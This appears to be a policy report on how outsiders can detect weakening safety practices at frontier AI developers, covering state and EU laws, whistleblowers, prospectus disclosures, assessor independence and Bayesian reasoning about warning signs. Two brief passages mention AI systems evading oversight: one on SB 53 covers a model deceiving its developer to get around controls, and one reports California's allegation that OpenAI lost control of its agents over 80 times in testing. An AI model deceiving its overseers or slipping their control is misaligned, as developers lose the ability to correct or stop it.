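SB 53, a California law, comes closest to revealing what can otherwise be seen only inside a company. A large developer must publish and explain any significant change to its safety framework within 30 days, so making such a change unannounced can now break the law. It must also send the state a summary of its risk assessments of models it uses internally, normally every three months. State officials might therefore notice if the assessments became less thorough, but the public would not, because California exempts the summaries from its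 public records law.

Incident reports are less useful as early warnings. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's deadline is much shorter, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but even a fast report of an accident comes after the harm.

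The Illinois audits could reveal skipped tests that nobody would otherwise report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the state's law the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The EU code also calls for developers to bring in independent evaluators in many cases, and sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but signing is a way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act.

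The American penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. The RAISE Act has the same cap for a first violation and a $3 million cap for later ones. Under the AI Act, the EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3 percent is $300 million, which is enough to change a decision about a launch. A $1 million fine probably isn't enough, although the bad publicity might be.

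None of these laws requires a company to publish how much computing power its safety teams get or how often managers overrule them. Outsiders still depend largely on employees for those facts.

### Which employees can speak?

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

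SB 53's whistleblower protection has two large gaps. First, an engineer who trains models and sees a colleague skip a test may not count as a safety employee, though California's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reports a suspected crime or regulatory violation to the government. Second, the people employees can report to under SB 53 don't include journalists or outside evaluators, so the law would not clearly have covered conversations with METR like those at issue in OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers.

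Drift may also break no law and pose no specific danger that an employee can identify. Larkfield's cut in testing time, for example, may not have broken any law. An employee who reported it to the attorney general would be taking a risk with little idea whether the law would protect them.

Anthropic's sale of shares in November gave its employees another way to report wrongdoing. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report that their employer misled investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, can pay them 10 to 30 percent of large penalties that result. The protection and payments make reporting more attractive, but they cover only falsehoods that matter to investors.

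### Should companies write the rules that auditors check?

Gallagher's deeper objection to these laws is that companies write the standards they are held to. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote for legal purposes, would probably find that it had. In Gallagher's view, this would show little, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to follow.

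The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that developers should take the lead in setting standards, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best ones. Biological weapons testing supports his argument, since a law that mandated the quick tests of 2023 would now require companies to spend time on tests that Anthropic's models mostly pass.

Gallagher accepts that lawmakers shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't think companies should either. In American accounting, a nonprofit board of experts writes the rules and the SEC oversees it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. The government would decide what results it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways to achieve them. Experts could then update the methods without waiting for a new law. But bodies that compete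 for business may do so by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis.

Some useful rules would hardly go out of date. A law could require companies to record when each test began and ended, who objected to a release, and who granted an exception, without specifying which tests to run. An auditor could compare these records from year to year, however much the tests had changed.

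An audit of whether a company follows its own rules is more useful for detecting drift than for judging safety, because drift is measured against the company's own promises. The auditor would also have to compare the current rules with earlier versions, since a company could otherwise pass every audit by weakening its rules first.

### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law gives companies a different reason to be frank. Anyone who sells shares to the American public must first file a prospectus that describes the main risks to investors. If it contains an important falsehood or omission, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

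Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

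The State of AI argues that such warnings used to do Anthropic little harm and even helped its brand, whereas a prospectus is a legal statement that investors can use against it. That makes an admission in a prospectus more credible than the same words in an essay. But companies list almost every risk because they fear lawsuits, so the length of Anthropic's list is weak evidence of how worried its managers are.

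The commercial passages are more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The company committed to embedded evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Mowshowitz also found that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

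These statements show how strong the pressure on Anthropic's promises will be, but not that it has broken any. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Executives have a reason to stress their sacrifices to critics and minimize them to investors, so a claim they make to both is easier to believe.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers little of what could go wrong for people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. A prospectus is written for investors, so a danger to other people belongs in it only if it could also hurt those who buy the shares.

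### Why liability can make promises vaguer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can punish companies for deceiving customers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can obtain records that no assessor could publish, but it usually keeps them confidential unless it brings a case. The inquiries began after the summer's break-ins, too late to give early warning of that harm.

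In the longer term, they may affect what companies claim. The FTC has long treated a company that breaks its own privacy policy as having deceived its customers. It could in principle treat a company that breaks a voluntary safety policy the same way, even if SB 53 doesn't cover that policy.

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps only up to a point. Suppose Larkfield can gain 10 in business by claiming that outside experts finish testing every model before release. If Larkfield is careful, the claim has a 5 percent chance of turning out false by accident. If Larkfield has drifted, the chance that the claim will turn out false is 60 percent. The table shows Larkfield's average gain from making the claim.

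| Penalty for a false claim | Careful company | Drifting company | Who makes the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.5 | 4 | Both |
| 100 | 5 | −50 | Careful company only |
| 300 | −5 | −170 | Neither |

With a penalty of 100, the claim is good evidence that the company is careful. If the penalty rises to 300, the careful company also switches to a phrase such as "we take testing seriously", which a court could not easily call false, and outsiders learn less.

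SB 53 reduces this problem by exempting statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. In the example, this exemption would lower the careful company's expected penalty much more than the drifting company's. A regulator could also demand specific facts, so that companies could not give vague answers. Fines for false statements work best when companies are also required to make some statements.

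### Can an assessor afford to be unwelcome?

When reviewers have inside access to a company, outsiders no longer have to guess what happened in its meetings, but they have to decide whether to trust the reviewers.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but unlike a bank, which cannot remove its examiners, Anthropic can end METR's access.

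METR is more independent in its finances than in its access, since it needs Anthropic's permission to look inside the company. It is funded mainly by donations, accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use large amounts of free computing from the companies it studies. Financial auditors are in some ways in the opposite position, since their clients pay them but the law requires listed companies to have an auditor.

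METR's conduct so far counts against the charge that it is too friendly. In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and criticised the survey as too small to show much about risk. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that conclusion partly on its own tests. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access, which a company with something to hide would have been unlikely to do.

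The reviews that would most severely test both the company and its assessor haven't happened yet. METR has disputed Anthropic's evidence but has agreed that catastrophic risk was low. If METR concluded that Anthropic should halt a valuable model, the company would have a strong reason to find a more agreeable assessor, and METR would know this while writing its review. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* relays a Reuters report that both companies negotiated for control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic admitted approving reports by its newer evaluators.

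OpenAI's choice of Goodfire shows another kind of dependence. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. Goodfire may improve OpenAI's models considerably, but outsiders should treat its silence as weaker evidence than METR's that no problem exists.

Several assessors with different funders would be harder to influence than one, particularly if a law guaranteed their access. Transluce's agreement offers a more modest protection by letting Transluce take disputes directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's full findings without redactions, so it will be unable to claim it didn't know about them, although the public may never learn what they were.

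Because access is voluntary, withdrawing it would be visible, and a company could struggle to explain it. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October feared that it would stop working with METR. A month later OpenAI announced new assessments with METR, so this has not happened so far. If OpenAI or Anthropic removed an assessor soon after a critical report, that would give outsiders better evidence of drift than most policy edits or resignations, even if the whole report stayed secret.

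## How strong must a sign be before anyone acts on it?

Most signs of drift also have innocent explanations, so outsiders have to decide how to respond while they are still unsure. The sensible response depends on how likely drift is and how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm or ignoring real drift.

### How far should a sign move an estimate?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 percent of AI companies are drifting, and that 60 percent of drifting companies publish a system card late, compared with 30 percent of the others. Out of 100 companies, 12 of the 20 drifting companies would publish late, and so would 24 of the other 80. Only 12 of the 36 late companies, or about 33 percent, would be drifting. Late publication is twice as common among drifting companies, but a company that publishes late is still probably not drifting.

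Odds make it easier to combine signs. The odds of drift start at 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A sign that is twice as common among drifting companies as among others doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. A second sign of equal strength doubles them again to 1 to 1, or 50 percent.

The second doubling is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that drift is the only reason they tend to occur together. A rushed launch, for example, might make a system card both late and short, so an observer who already knows the card was late learns little from its being short. If, among companies with late cards, short cards are only 1.1 times as common at drifting companies as at others, a short card raises the probability of drift from 33 percent to about 35 percent.

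Nobody knows the real percentages, but the arithmetic helps show where people disagree. Someone who first put the chance that the company was drifting at 50 percent would reach 67 percent after the first sign. Two people who start with different estimates can therefore agree on how strong a sign a late system card is and still disagree about how likely the company is to be drifting.

### One missing document, many headlines

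Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, listed commitments that Google had made at the White House, to the G7 and in Seoul, and appeared to have broken. More criticism followed when the card appeared, and in August, when 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter.

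Most of the evidence against Google over these five months concerned one missing document. Even the broken promises weren't separate signs, because a single omission could break all of them. Later coverage added some facts, including how short the card was, but far fewer than a reader might have assumed from the number of headlines.

Experiments show how easily people mistake one repeated source for several independent ones. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people invented articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that cited four different experts, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one article on each side. Compared with the third group, confidence in the optimistic view was 15 points higher on a 100-point scale in the group with four experts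 and 13 points higher in the group with one. Readers might have assumed that each journalist had checked the expert's claims, so the researchers repeated the test with student essays, whose writers couldn't have done so. The four-source and one-source groups then differed by one point.

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports a similar error when people had money at stake. In one task, four computers estimated a quantity as 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. Some participants instead received the 12 and three messages that each averaged the 12 with one of the other estimates. Averaging these four numbers gives 9.88, because the 12 is counted several times. Participants knew exactly how the messages were calculated, but many still double-counted. Most answered correctly after seeing the original estimates and the messages side by side.

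That suggests listing the underlying facts before counting the reports. For example, the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, questions whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has enough resources. It cites a statement that another group of critics, Not For Private Gain, published eleven months earlier, so someone who reads both has found a single concern.

### When is a response worth its cost?

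Doctors have a rule for how likely a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Pauker and Kassirer. The same rule works for drift. Let p be the probability that a company is drifting, C the loss caused by responding to a false alarm, and L the loss that a response prevents when the alarm is true. On average, a response prevents a loss of p × L and causes a loss of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile if the first amount is larger, which happens when p is greater than C/(C + L).

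Asking a company for its testing records costs little, even if it has done nothing wrong. If C is 1 and L is 9, the request is worthwhile above 10 percent. A drastic step, such as banning a model, might have a C of 6 and an L of 4, so it is worthwhile only above 60 percent. (These numbers are also invented.)

| What the observer knows | Probability of drift | Ask for records? | Take the drastic step? |
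| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only that 20% of companies drift | 20% | Yes | No |
| One sign | 33% | Yes | No |
| One sign, and another that mostly follows from it | 35% | Yes | No |
| Two independent signs | 50% | Yes | No |
| Three independent signs | 67% | Yes | Yes |

In this example it makes sense to ask every company for records before any sign appears, which supports routine disclosure and audits. The table also shows the danger of double-counting. An observer who mistook three reports of one missing document for three independent signs would reach 67 percent and take the drastic step. If the second and third reports each had a ratio of only 1.1, the correct figure would be about 38 percent.

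Records are valuable because they can change the decision. Suppose the records of 80 percent of drifting companies, and 10 percent of others, show that managers repeatedly overruled safety staff. If one earlier sign had put the probability of drift at 33 percent, finding this pattern would raise it to 80 percent, and clean records would lower it to 10 percent. Doctors also test before they treat. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, point out that no doctor would prescribe chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on a lung without further tests.

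Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports on a September 2026 complaint in which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control. A good response would be for a regulator to simply ask whether the assessments exist and when OpenAI finished them. Never having done them would be much more serious than publishing them late.

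### Why people set different thresholds

Someone who thinks drift could lead to a catastrophe will set L much higher. If the drastic step avoided a loss of 54 instead of 4, it would be worth taking whenever the probability of drift was above 10 percent, and one weak sign would be more than enough to justify it. Many arguments about whether to act against a company may therefore be about the stakes rather than the evidence.

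But L includes only the loss that the response would prevent, which is smaller if a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model. C can also be larger than it looks, because wrongly punishing a careful company may send its customers to a careless one. These points weaken the case for drastic action against a single company much more than the case for asking questions.

People may also be too slow to act. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations suggest treating a common form of tuberculosis when its probability is above about 2 or 3 percent, but most doctors say they would wait until it reached 20 to 50 percent. This may be because doctors feel worse about harm they cause by treating a patient than about harm they allow by not treating. Officials who fear blame for wrongly stopping a company could hesitate in the same way.

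Jacobs and colleagues tested a way to make these judgements explicit. Groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, listed the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, then divided 100 points among those harms. The share given to the harms of acting wrongly became the threshold for acting. The threshold for isolating someone who might have had COVID-19 early in the pandemic was 43 percent. Regulators, developers and members of the public could set thresholds for AI in the same way before an alarm, when nobody knows which company they will hurt.

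### Who can respond, and how fast?

The people who can respond fastest often have the least power to make a company change.

| Who | Modest response | Drastic response | Likely speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Ask questions or object internally | Resign or report the company | Hours or days |
| Customers | Ask for test results | Change supplier | Days for individuals, months for firms under contract |
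| Investors | Ask questions before buying shares | Sell shares or replace directors | Minutes to sell, months to change a board |
| Regulators | Request records | Sue or block a transaction | Weeks to ask, months to sue |
| Courts | Order a company to produce documents | Forbid an activity or impose a penalty | Months or years |

Public criticism and pressure from staff can change a developer's policy within days, as when OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement agreements. Investors can push a developer toward its safety commitments or away from them. OpenAI's shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months, and could use this power against directors who put safety ahead of profit.

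California's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows that a regulator can take months to act even after obvious harm. The attack lasted about two and a half days in July 2026. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the state's attorney general opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by 2 October. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported on 17 November that the state had sued, about four months after the attack.

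The dispute also shows that a company may not hand over records when asked. California alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. California also alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* reports OpenAI's reply that it has published technical reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Refusing to produce records can be a further sign of drift, but a careful company that expects a lawsuit may also disclose as little as possible on its lawyers' advice.

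Some regulators were already investigating OpenAI before the break-in, but on other subjects. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported in June that a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating user safety, data practices and child protection at the company. Nothing in the investigation's reported scope would have led officials to OpenAI's test environments.

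### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept some control

When OpenAI tried to change its legal structure, outside pressure worked before a specific harm had occurred. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a business under the nonprofit's control to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed ending that control. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose, would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

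An open letter asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's planned move to for-profit status. It argued that the plan threatened OpenAI's founding purpose and would remove the safeguards protecting that purpose (ProMarket, *OpenAI abandons move to for-profit status after backlash*, 2025). On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

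The final agreement came in October. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and compares the result with both the proposal and the earlier structure:

| Feature | Earlier structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing | Safety and security decisions, and the choice of directors |
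| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| What is its financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

Pressure therefore preserved much of what the proposal would have removed, but the nonprofit still ended up with less control than before. The most important gain for safety may be the power of the Safety and Security Committee. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. However, almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of those who would have to resist commercial pressure are also subject to it.

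OpenAI's own explanation makes this unusually good evidence that pressure mattered. Part of the result may also have had a commercial motive. *Not For Private Gain* cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk.

The attorneys general had bargaining power and time, which most outsiders lack. They already had legal authority over the nonprofit, and OpenAI didn't want them to object to a deal it hadn't yet completed. Delaware's review lasted more than a year, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation of about a year and a half. A model can go from training to release in much less time.

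The agreement didn't prevent the Hugging Face break-in less than nine months later, and nobody can tell whether the earlier structure would have. The case shows that pressure can preserve a safeguard, but people inside the company still have to use it.

### What did pressure on Google achieve?

The effect of pressure is harder to judge in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that a model card was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn's article appeared on 9 April, and Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. The criticism may have hurried Google, but the company had already promised the card. Fortune reported that Google also called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

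Google offered an innocent explanation for the delay, that the model was a preview and a detailed technical report would follow once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. But the public was already using the preview, and so was already exposed to any danger it posed. The delay was also weak evidence about Google in particular, because OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research weeks late, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too thin.

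*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) describes the later dispute. The first card was only six pages long, and Google appeared to provide a fuller report in late June. In August, the lawmakers complained that Google had refused to confirm whether government testers had examined the model. Google then said that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers. This answer is the clearest result of the pressure, because Google had not given it when asked in April. The statement didn't include the test dates, which the lawmakers had also requested.

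Google's later practice looks better. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 19 February 2026, the day the model came out. Embarrassment over the earlier delay and the new laws on AI transparency may both have contributed. To find out whether Google had tested the model carefully, an outsider would still have to read the card and judge the tests.

### When criticism rewards secrecy

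Pressure can also lead companies to hide things. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company, wants to weaken a safety rule. If it announces the change, it will lose 5 units through criticism. If it edits the rule silently, it has a 30 percent chance of getting caught and losing 10 units. It loses only 3 units on average by editing silently, so it has a reason to keep quiet.

Outsiders can change this calculation. If better monitoring raised the chance of discovery to 60 percent, the silent edit would lose Larkfield 6 on average, and it would do better to announce the change. Critics could also go easier on companies that explain their changes. They can oppose the new rule and still count the announcement in the company's favour, and they can reserve their harshest criticism for concealed changes.

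Credit for good conduct helps too. AI Lab Watch urges companies to adopt good safety measures, announce them, and demonstrate them where relevant, so that they get credit and rivals feel pressure to follow. If companies hear from outsiders only when something goes wrong, they have less reason to publish anything.

### Should outsiders name their tripwires in advance?

A tripwire is a specific event that outsiders agree in advance will trigger a response. For example, they might agree to ask for the test dates if a system card isn't public on release day. A plan to "watch for signs of declining transparency" is too vague to be a tripwire, because people could argue about whether transparency had declined.

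The strongest reason to name tripwires early is that observers can otherwise choose their evidence afterwards. Suppose there are ten independent signs, each of which appears at 60 percent of drifting companies and 30 percent of others. A drifting company is almost certain to show at least one, but a company that isn't drifting also has about a 97 percent chance of doing so. Someone who searches until a sign turns up will find one at nearly every company and learn almost nothing. A company's defender can make the opposite mistake by deciding after each sign appears that it never mattered.

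Not For Private Gain tried to avoid this problem in November 2025 by naming five indicators to track over the following year as signs of whether OpenAI was using its new structure to advance its charitable mission. One was whether the nonprofit would appoint a new independent director with relevant expertise. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met at least the main part of this test.

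The *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the "bare minimum", pointed out that it came about six weeks before a legal deadline, and suggested it was a publicity move after the Hugging Face break-in. Some of this criticism is fair. The agreement with the attorneys general already required a second director who didn't sit on the company's board, so even a company that had drifted would probably have appointed one. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards. But the agreement didn't require OpenAI to choose someone known for worrying about AI risk, and an observer who had said in advance that expertise would be a good sign should count this choice as one.

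A company can satisfy the wording of a fixed tripwire without serving its purpose. If outsiders promised to object to fewer than ten days of testing, Larkfield could leave a model in the test queue for ten days but test it for only two. The other tripwires on Not For Private Gain's list are harder to game but also harder to judge. Observers can easily see whether the nonprofit has a new director, but not whether directors "take their dual loyalties seriously".

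Outsiders can reduce gaming by combining public tripwires with inspections that a company can't predict. They can also publish a date for reviewing the tripwires, so that they can correct a bad one without changing it during a dispute. Companies can help by naming their own tripwires, as some already do with the thresholds in their safety frameworks.

The response to a tripwire matters as much as its wording. A tripwire that led straight to a ban would discourage frank reporting, an argument Karnofsky made about Anthropic's old thresholds. A request for records is a better first response, because it would put little burden on an honest company and give outsiders more information before they decided on anything drastic.
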